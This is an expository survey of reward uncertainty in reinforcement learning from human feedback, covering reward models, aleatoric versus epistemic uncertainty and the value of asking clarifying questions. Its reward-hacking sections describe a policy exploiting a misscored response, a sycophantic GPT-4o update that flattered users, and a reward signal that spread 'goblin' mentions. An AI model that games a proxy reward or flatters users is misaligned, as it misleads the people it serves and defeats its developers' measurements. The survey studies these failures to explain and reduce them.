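# Uncertainty About Reward: How It Is Represented and How Agents Act on It

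## Reward functions, reward models and why they can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high reward. The reward is a number that the reward function assigns to each state, action or response. Standard methods treat this function as known, but it can be wrong because people either write it or supply the judgements from which a computer learns it, and people forget things, contradict themselves and disagree with one another. Researchers who study reward uncertainty therefore give the agent a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single number, and ask how the agent should then act.

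### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives as its first example a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in general a probability for each action in each state. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the policy shifts towards the actions that earned more reward.

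The formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

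$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 in a row add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A language model that answers a single prompt faces a simpler problem. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so there are no future rewards to plan for or discount. This is called a contextual bandit (a "bandit" is a slot machine, and the "context" is the prompt). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), explains that many methods for training language models treat the problem this way. The aim is to make $r(x,y)$, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, large on average. In a conversation with several turns, a response can affect later prompts, so future rewards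 matter again.

### Where the reward comes from

The thermostat's designer wrote down its reward. Designers still do this for language models when a program can check the result, such as by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known solution. No one can write such a rule for tact. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. Most people can see at once that the first is better, but few could state the rule they applied.

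Comparing two answers is also easier than writing an ideal one, so developers collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts reward. They usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, and Lambert gives its approximate scale. Developers first train the model to imitate about 10,000 good responses. They then have people compare responses to about 33,000 prompts and fit the reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes responses to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Leading developers now run many such rounds and also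 use rewards that a program can check.

### From comparisons to a number

To get from "people preferred A to B" to a number for each, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, people choose A with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. The probability is the same if the rewards are 102 and 101, so comparisons reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

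Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to older work on how people choose, among other things, between means of transport. In this model, a person perceives $r(A)$ plus some random noise and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. To fit a reward model, the training algorithm works backwards from the recorded choices to the rewards that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards is ln(73/27), or about 1. The model treats people's choices as random, but each response's reward is still a single number.

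Training against that number needs a brake, because a policy free to chase it will find the reward model's mistakes. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after the imitation stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the objective becomes

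$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference. The best policy has a simple form. It takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the results sum to 1.

In a made-up example, the reference model gives response A with probability 0.5, response B with probability 0.499 and a strange response C with probability 0.001. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The reward model scores A and B correctly, but its training data contained nothing like C, and it gives C a score of 10.

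| Policy | Probability of C | Expected reward by the reward model | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Optimum with β = 5 | 0.5% | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 81% | 8.46 | 0.32 |

Training with a strong penalty raises the true reward slightly. If the penalty is weak, the policy learns to give mostly response C, which the reference model gives only once in a thousand times and the reward model scores wrongly. The measured reward then rises sharply while the true reward collapses. The penalty limits the damage from this error but doesn't correct it, and the reward model still gives C a score of 10.

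### How a proxy goes wrong

In this example, the reward model's score is a proxy reward, which the agent receives in place of a true reward that nobody has fully written down. The two rewards differ for several reasons.

A proxy reward leaves out some of what people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as lossy compression: many qualities, including truthfulness, tone and safety, are reduced to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. User ratings leave things out too, because people can like an answer that isn't good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and withdrew it within days. The update had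 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A reward model can also be wrong because its training data is limited. Even a large set of comparisons covers only a tiny part of the possible prompts and replies. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, criticizes standard models for outputting a single number without the uncertainty that comes from a finite dataset.

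The labels are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, but the Bradley-Terry model in its usual form assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Suppose 60 of 100 people firmly want blunt advice and 40 firmly want gentle advice. The fitted difference in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of bluntness. A hundred people who all slightly preferred bluntness and chose somewhat erratically could produce the same difference.

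Optimisation makes these errors worse. Wang and colleagues argue that early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Response C in the table is an example. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

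### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy reward without doing well on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Leaving the difficult terms out of a reward usually isn't enough to make it unhackable. Expected return is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and if two linear functions point in different directions, some change of behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities), two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent no guidance.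 This is a worst-case result, because it shows that some change of behaviour would raise the proxy return and lower the true return but doesn't show that training will lead to that change.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this signal tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so they had nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as other responses did.

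OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion outside that setting. Model-written responses, including some that mentioned goblins, had ended up in the data for later training. In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit.

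The proxy rewarded mentions of goblins, which nobody wanted. It is less clear whether the case meets the stricter definition, because OpenAI measured a rise in the words and not a fall in the quality of answers. The problem was easy to miss because no evaluation score dropped and nothing in the reward signal separated the accidental part of the reward from the intended part.

### Making the reward a random quantity

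One response to these problems is to represent the reward with a probability distribution instead of a single number. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before there is any evidence. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the observation would be if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the posterior. The expected reward is the average across candidates, weighted by these probabilities, and the variance is the average squared distance from that expectation, with the same weights.

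Suppose two candidate reward functions score a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The first rewards accuracy and gives the short answer 2 and the long one 1. The second rewards length and gives the short answer 1 and the long one 2. If both candidates are equally likely at first, the short answer has an expected reward of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. An annotator then picks the short answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this choice has a probability of 0.73 under the accuracy candidate and 0.27 under the length candidate, and these become the candidates' posterior probabilities. The short answer's expected reward rises to 1.73 and its variance falls to 0.20. A conventional reward model outputs only one number for each answer, so it doesn't represent this variance.

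For language models, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give each prompt $x$ and response $y$ a distribution of rewards, $r \sim p(r \mid x, y)$, instead of a single reward. Developers might estimate this distribution by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. The spread can reflect the learner's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) or real differences among the people judging the responses (aleatoric uncertainty).

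Decision theorists began studying a version of this problem in the 1970s under the name adaptive utility, where utility means how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot observed that the usual theory lets people revise their probabilities when they learn something new but makes no provision for revising their utilities, and they proposed that people learn their own tastes too. Their *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987) describes a consumer who tries different brands of a product partly to find out which one to prefer. Early purchases are an investment in information, and the more the consumer invests at the start, the sooner the uncertainty shrinks. An agent that works for other people has a harder task, because it can't learn their tastes by trying the product itself and has to learn from what they say and do.

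The theory then received little attention until Houlding worked on its foundations in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility* (2008) and extended to it the standard concepts of risk aversion and the value of information (the expected gain from learning something before choosing). *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) added the concept of trial aversion, a reluctance to pick an option when one is very unsure how much one will like the result.

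## Ignorance and noise: two kinds of uncertainty about reward

An agent may be unsure how much reward a reply will earn because it has seen too little evidence, or because people react to that reply in different ways. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic (relating to knowledge). The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric (relating to chance), and no reference book can remove it.

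### Three replies

Suppose a chatbot can give a user one of three replies. Reply A pleases half of all users (reward +1) and displeases the other half (−1). Thousands of ratings have established this split, but the chatbot can't predict which half a new user belongs to. Reply B is untried. It will either please everyone or displease everyone, and the chatbot assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Reply C is known to give a reward of 0.2 for every user.

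For the next user, A and B each have an even chance of +1 or −1, so the agent's predictions for them are identical, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. But after one user rates B, the agent knows how everyone will react to it, whereas it learns nothing from another rating of A. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with coins. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a probability of 1/2 for heads, because averaging over the possible biases hides how unsure the agent is about them.

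To keep the difference visible, the agent has to keep its hypotheses separate. Let $\theta$ stand for one hypothesis about how users respond, and let $R$ be the reward of a given reply for a user picked at random. The law of total variance then splits the variance of $R$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(R)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

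The aleatoric part is the variance that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, averaged over the hypotheses. The epistemic part is the variance of the mean reward across hypotheses. A has only one hypothesis, under which rewards have a variance of 1, so the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. B has two hypotheses, with means of +1 and −1 and no variance within either, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1.

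Most replies involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose either 80% or 20% of users like a reply, and the agent considers both equally likely. The mean reward is 0.6 under the first hypothesis and −0.6 under the second, and the variance under each is 0.64. The total variance is again 1, of which 0.64 is aleatoric and 0.36 is epistemic. If the agent asks one user, who likes the reply, the probability of the 80% hypothesis rises to 0.8. The epistemic part then falls to 0.23, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.64.

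The distinction also matters when the agent gives the same reply to many people. With 10,000 independent users, the aleatoric part of the variance of the average reward shrinks by a factor of 10,000, while the epistemic part stays the same. The average reward from A will almost certainly be close to 0, but the average from B will be exactly +1 or −1.

### Uncertainty about a preference label

The label on a comparison has only two values, and its uncertainty is easier to measure with entropy. If the label has probability $p$ of going one way, its entropy is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the outcome is certain. Writing $Y$ for the label, the matching split is

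$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information, which is how much we would expect learning the true hypothesis to reduce uncertainty about the label. *RewardUQ* credits both formulas to *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), which used them to choose informative data and to let an agent weigh the two sources of risk separately.

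The two splits can differ greatly for the same reply. Suppose users compare each of the three replies with a neutral one worth 0 to everyone, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reply | Mean reward | Reward variance: aleatoric | Reward variance: epistemic | Label entropy: aleatoric | Label entropy: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
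| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 bits | 0 |

All of the uncertainty about B's reward is epistemic, but most of the uncertainty about its label is aleatoric. Even if B pleases everyone, a user will choose it over the neutral reply only 73% of the time, so one label is weaker evidence about B than an honest report of its reward would be.

The Bradley-Terry model puts all the randomness into people's choices, so *RewardUQ* counts any uncertainty about the reward itself as epistemic. Such a model cannot distinguish reply A from a reply that leaves everyone indifferent, and gives both a fitted reward of 0. In a rival model, each reward is normally distributed around its mean, so the reward itself has some aleatoric uncertainty. The extra noise pulls the predicted choice probabilities towards 50%.

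### Quantities that are easy to confuse

A reward function scores every reply, so a distribution over reward functions also captures which replies are good or bad together. Suppose another reply pleases everyone exactly when B displeases everyone. Each reply has a mean reward of 0 and a variance of 1. Separate distributions for the two replies would not capture that one of them must be good, and that a user shown both would therefore be sure to like one.

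In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) draw reward functions at random, have the policy produce several replies, and count only the best reply under each function. When $m$ reward functions are equally likely and each accepts a different reply, the best policy gives each of those replies probability $1/m$.

They call the randomness over reward functions epistemic, but they also want it to cover differences in human judgement. The same list of functions and probabilities can describe either, so a reader can't tell from the list alone which is meant. If the uncertainty is epistemic, one draw fixes the reward function for all users, whereas if people's judgements differ, there is a new draw for each user.

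Noise in the observed reward is different from disagreement between users. Suppose a reply has a fixed true reward, but careless raters report it with random errors of variance 1. The average of 100 independent ratings then has an error variance of only 0.01, and the errors never made users better or worse off. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats several annotations of the same behaviour as noisy samples of one proxy reward and calls their spread aleatoric. That treatment fits careless raters better than it fits A, whose +1s and −1s are accurate reports from people who disagree.

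Even when the reward function is completely known, chance in the environment can also make the outcome vary. A gambler who knows every prize in a lottery still doesn't know what a ticket will win. Distributional reinforcement learning deals with this case by learning the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. Its name resembles "distributional reward model", but its distribution reflects randomness in what happens after an action, not uncertainty about what those outcomes are worth. GX-Chen and colleagues also draw this distinction.

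Finally, a comparison can be hard to predict simply because the two rewards are close. In the table, users choose C over the neutral reply about 55% of the time, so the label is nearly a coin toss even though the agent knows both rewards exactly. *RewardUQ* notes that some methods measure uncertainty by the gap between two estimated rewards, which leaves out uncertainty about the rewards themselves. This measure can understate confidence in the rewards, as it would for C, or overstate it. In the earlier example, the reward model gave a strange response a score of 10, far from the scores of the other responses, so the measure would have indicated high confidence where the model had no relevant data.

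### Cases that test the distinction

Reply A's variance is aleatoric only because part of the context, the user's identity, is hidden from the agent. Suppose the agent learns that every user is either an expert or a novice, and that one group likes A and the other dislikes it, but not which group likes it. For an expert, A now has the same structure as B, because the reward is either +1 for all experts or −1 for all experts, with even odds. One expert's reaction shows the agent which group likes A, and after that A's reward has no variance for any user whose group the agent can see.

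Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that when two classes of data overlap, adding a feature can separate them, which removes aleatoric uncertainty. The added feature also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the learner has more to learn and needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice, although more data of the same kind can't.

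An annotator who changes their mind is harder to classify. Suppose they prefer a blunt reply on Monday and a gentle one on Tuesday. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, count shifts of mood and context within one person as aleatoric uncertainty, along with differences between people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats randomness and ambiguity in preference data in much the same way. This is a reasonable default, but the two labels have at least three possible explanations. If one label was a slip, the reward never changed, and repeating the question will average the slips out. If the annotator's mood changed, both labels were right on the day. If the annotator learned something between the two labels, the agent should give more weight to the later one.

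The last explanation is a problem for any estimate of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that we can learn about a coin's bias from a run of tosses only if nobody swaps the coin between tosses. If opinions drift, old labels are evidence about an outdated reward function, and the formulas above will underestimate uncertainty unless the hypotheses allow for drift.

A user might ask how to get to Cambridge without saying whether they mean the one in England or the one in Massachusetts. If half the annotators assume each, the labels will split evenly, and more labels on the same prompt will only confirm the split. By that test the uncertainty is aleatoric. At that point in the conversation, the missing information limits what any model could predict, but a chatbot that is allowed another turn can reduce the uncertainty by asking which Cambridge the user means. *Reexamining the Aleatoric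 and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses follow-up questions to show how the classification can change. It takes its argument from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who call an uncertainty aleatoric when the modeller decides to stop trying to reduce it.

Some questions have no settled answer, such as whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth if the patient once asked not to know. Suppose thoughtful annotators split evenly on this. If the true reward is the approval of whoever reads the reply, the case is like reply A. If there is a right answer that people haven't found, the case is closer to reply B, except that collecting more opinions may never reveal which hypothesis is true. If people can't agree on what would make an answer right, nobody can write down the hypotheses. *The frame problem in quantitative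 practice* (2026) uses a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and models in an analysis are adequate at all. Neither formula measures this, because both take the set of hypotheses as given.

### Is the distinction objective?

These cases bear on an old dispute about whether aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the world or to the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) compares this dispute to the one between frequentists, who treat a probability as a stable frequency, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both kinds of uncertainty depend on the available inputs, the possible outputs, the set of hypotheses and the process that produces the data, even though the randomness of a coin toss, their starting example, seems objective.

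Physics offers the best case for objective noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that a richer model can often explain apparent noise, but argues that this has limits in fundamental physics, where the theory itself contains randomness. Human preferences don't obviously have such a limit. A finer description of the user, their situation and their mood might always explain a little more of the disagreement, so the relative view seems right for reward.

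A more radical criticism is that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to cover more concepts than two words can distinguish. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find that the literature uses "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, all of which can differ. They propose to start from a decision and define uncertainty as the loss the agent expects when it makes the best choice its beliefs allow. This expected loss is the variance if the agent guesses a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if it states probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. How much of the uncertainty is reducible then depends on the loss, the learning method and how the agent collects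 data.

On this account, the terms in the entropy formula are only estimates of what more data would do, and the estimates can be poor. Suppose an agent knows nothing about what fraction of users will like a new reply, so it treats all fractions from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its uncertainty about the first user's reaction is 1 bit, which the formula divides into 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Unlimited ratings will remove none of that bit if the reply turns out to resemble A, and all of it if everyone turns out to like the reply. The 0.28 bits is the right average over the agent's prior beliefs, but it may be far off for this particular reply.

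Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. The ICLR Blogposts article considers a learner that has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1, as has an agent facing reply B. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses remaining, since only two are left. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to separate in practice. The article reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates, so inputs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

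All the hypotheses may also be wrong. In *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty often neglect model bias, the error from a set of hypotheses too simple to contain the truth. For example, a reward model that can represent only a preference for length might estimate precisely how much people like long replies. Its epistemic variance would then fall towards zero, even though it had learned nothing about how much people value accuracy.

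*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports a recent argument that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" make sense once the modeller says what is allowed to change. More data, extra features and a richer set of hypotheses may each make a different part of the uncertainty reducible. This fits the hard cases well. A's variance is aleatoric for an agent that can only collect more anonymous ratings, but at least partly epistemic for an agent that can identify the users.

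Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some such qualification is necessary. Young constructs a case in which two claims that many researchers hold together cannot both be true, namely that epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information in the entropy formula and that it is the part more training data would remove. In a version for reward, two candidate reward functions agree completely about casual conversation but disagree about medical advice. If all the training comparisons come from casual conversation, both candidates stay equally likely however many comparisons there are. The mutual information for a medical question is therefore high and never falls, even though a single medical comparison would show which candidate is right if people answered without error.

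Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can. The boundary is less sharp when the training data contains a few relevant examples. If one comparison in a thousand concerned medicine, the agent would need roughly a thousand comparisons before its uncertainty about medicine fell much.

One could object that by "more data" researchers only mean that some data or other would help. Young replies that their systems implement the phrase literally, since a common procedure responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. In the medical case, that would mean paying annotators for more casual conversations, none of which could help distinguish the two reward functions.

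## When uncertainty about reward changes nothing

An agent can know how uncertain a reward is, and which kind of uncertainty it faces, and still have no reason to act differently. The chatbot from the earlier example expects a reward of 0 from replies A and B and 0.2 from reply C, so for a single user it picks C. It would make the same choice if A and B were certain to earn 0.

This carries over to agents that plan many steps ahead, provided that four conditions hold:

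- The agent maximises expected return.
- It learns nothing more about the reward before it has finished acting.
- It has nobody to whom it can hand the decision.
- Its uncertainty about the reward is independent of how the world responds to its actions.

The best policy is then the one that is best for the average reward function, and nothing else about the distribution matters.

### Why only the average counts

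Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for an agent that infers reward functions from an expert's behaviour. For a policy $\pi$, let $w_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return under a reward function $R$ is

$$V^\pi(R) = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,R(s)$$

The number of visits depends on the policy and the environment but not on $R$, so the return is linear in the reward. Averaging over the possible reward functions therefore gives

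$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^\pi(R)\big] = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] = V^\pi(\bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward function. This equation holds for every policy, so whichever policy has the highest value on the left also has the highest value on the right.

The average reward function can differ from the most probable one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a robot whose designer wrote a reward for grass, dirt and a target but forgot that the robot might meet lava. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 90% chance that lava is harmless and a 10% chance that crossing it loses 100 points, while a detour loses 4. Crossing is better under the most probable reward function, but under the average one it loses 10 points, so a robot that plans with the average takes the detour. An agent that plans with only the most probable reward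 function can therefore do worse than one that keeps the whole distribution, even if the latter uses the distribution only to compute the average.

A robot that maximises expected reward will drive straight across lava if it thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, because the average is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in an appendix that maximising expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". They instead made their robot avoid risk by planning for the worst of several sampled reward functions.

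Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's shortfall as the difference between its return and the best return possible under the true reward. They claim that the policy that is optimal for the average reward minimises the expected shortfall, whichever $p$-norm is used to combine the shortfalls from different starting states. Their proof supports this only when the shortfalls are added up. Consider two starting states and two equally likely reward functions. One policy falls short by 1 in the first state under one function and by 1 in the second state under the other. Another policy falls short by 1 in the first state and 1.1 in the second under one function, and by nothing under the other. The first policy has the lower expected total, 1 against 1.05. But an agent that wants to minimise the larger of the two shortfalls should choose the second policy, because its expected larger shortfall is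 0.55, against 1 for the first.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the result to environments with infinitely many states. They use it to justify training a network to predict only the average reward. Their proof allows the rewards of different states to be correlated in any way. For example, if reply B pleases everyone exactly when another reply displeases everyone, that correlation does not change the expected return of either.

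### Adding a KL penalty

The KL penalty used in training language models leaves the result intact. It depends on the policy and the reference model but not on the reward, so averaging over rewards doesn't change it:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

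If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A and B 31% each and C 38%. This policy is random only because of the penalty, and it would be the same if the rewards of A and B were certain to be 0.

Hahami and colleagues derive two formulas in which uncertainty matters under a KL penalty. In the optimistic one, a reply with reward $r$ is "optimal" with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the agent averages those probabilities over the possible rewards instead of averaging the rewards themselves. With $\beta = 1$, B's effective reward rises from 0 to 0.43, and B overtakes C. In the pessimistic one, an imaginary adversary shifts the distribution towards low rewards, subject to a penalty, and B's effective reward falls to −0.43. Both formulas replace expected reward with a non-linear function of the reward, so neither is a counterexample.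 Both also give A the same score as B, since the two replies have the same distribution of rewards for a single user.

### When reward and world are linked

The proof holds $w_\pi$ fixed while averaging over $R$. If the agent is also unsure how the environment works, this step requires that uncertainty to be independent of the uncertainty about $R$.

Suppose an assistant can order a user's lunch from a restaurant that sends either curry or soup. The user likes one dish (+1) and dislikes the other (−1). The assistant has no idea which dish the user likes or which will arrive, but the user is a regular and the restaurant always sends the dish they like, so ordering is worth 1. If the assistant averages the reward for each dish first, both come to 0, and a sandwich worth 0.2 looks better than ordering. It gets the right value only if it calculates the return under each combination of taste and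 restaurant behaviour and then averages those returns.

*Supervised Reward Inference* makes rewards and trajectories independent in its proof by drawing them separately. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) explicitly assumes this independence, and also assumes that the rewards of different states are independent of one another. It needs the second assumption because it computes the variance of the return, which depends on how rewards vary together.

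### When the agent can learn more

An agent that can find out about the reward before choosing has a use for its uncertainty. Without further information, the chatbot picks C and earns 0.2. If it first gets a perfectly reliable answer about B, then half the time it learns that B pleases everyone and earns 1, and half the time it falls back on C and earns 0.2. Its expected reward is now 0.6, so the answer is worth 0.4. In general, the value of information is

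$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[R(y)\mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$$

The expected value of asking about the reward, before subtracting any penalty for asking, is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is positive only if some possible answer would change the agent's choice.

More survey data about A is worth nothing, because thousands of ratings have already shown that half of users like it, and another thousand would leave its mean at 0. Asking the present user whether they like A is worth 0.4, the same as asking about B. With 1,000 users, and each question reducing reward by 0.1, the two differ. The chatbot can ask about B once and use the answer for all users, which gains 400 in total, less 0.1 for the question. It has to ask every user about A, for a net gain of 300. The main reason to explore is that an answer may be used many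 times.

Real answers are less reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user who compares B with a neutral reply picks the better one 73% of the time. A favourable comparison raises B's mean reward to 0.46, which is enough to beat C, so the comparison is worth 0.13. If C's reward were 0.5, the comparison would be worth nothing, although the agent would learn just as much about B.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that an agent that asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty may favour questions with no bearing on the task. Their assistant, REVOIR, applies decision theory from the 1960s to language models. A model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, updates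 the weights after each one, and estimates how good the best action would then be. The assistant asks only if the expected reward after asking, minus a penalty for the question, is higher than the value of acting at once.

On ADAPT, a test of household planning for users with particular preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. An assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users, so the test does not show how well REVOIR would predict real people's answers.

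An agent can also learn by acting. Say the chatbot gives B straight away and replaces it with C if the user objects. If the mistake reduces the reward by $c$ and a question reduces it by $q$, acting first is worth $0.6 - c/2$ and asking first is worth $0.6 - q$, so the chatbot should act first whenever $c$ is less than $2q$. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when simulated users could correct an answer with little effort, REVOIR often estimated that a question would add nothing.

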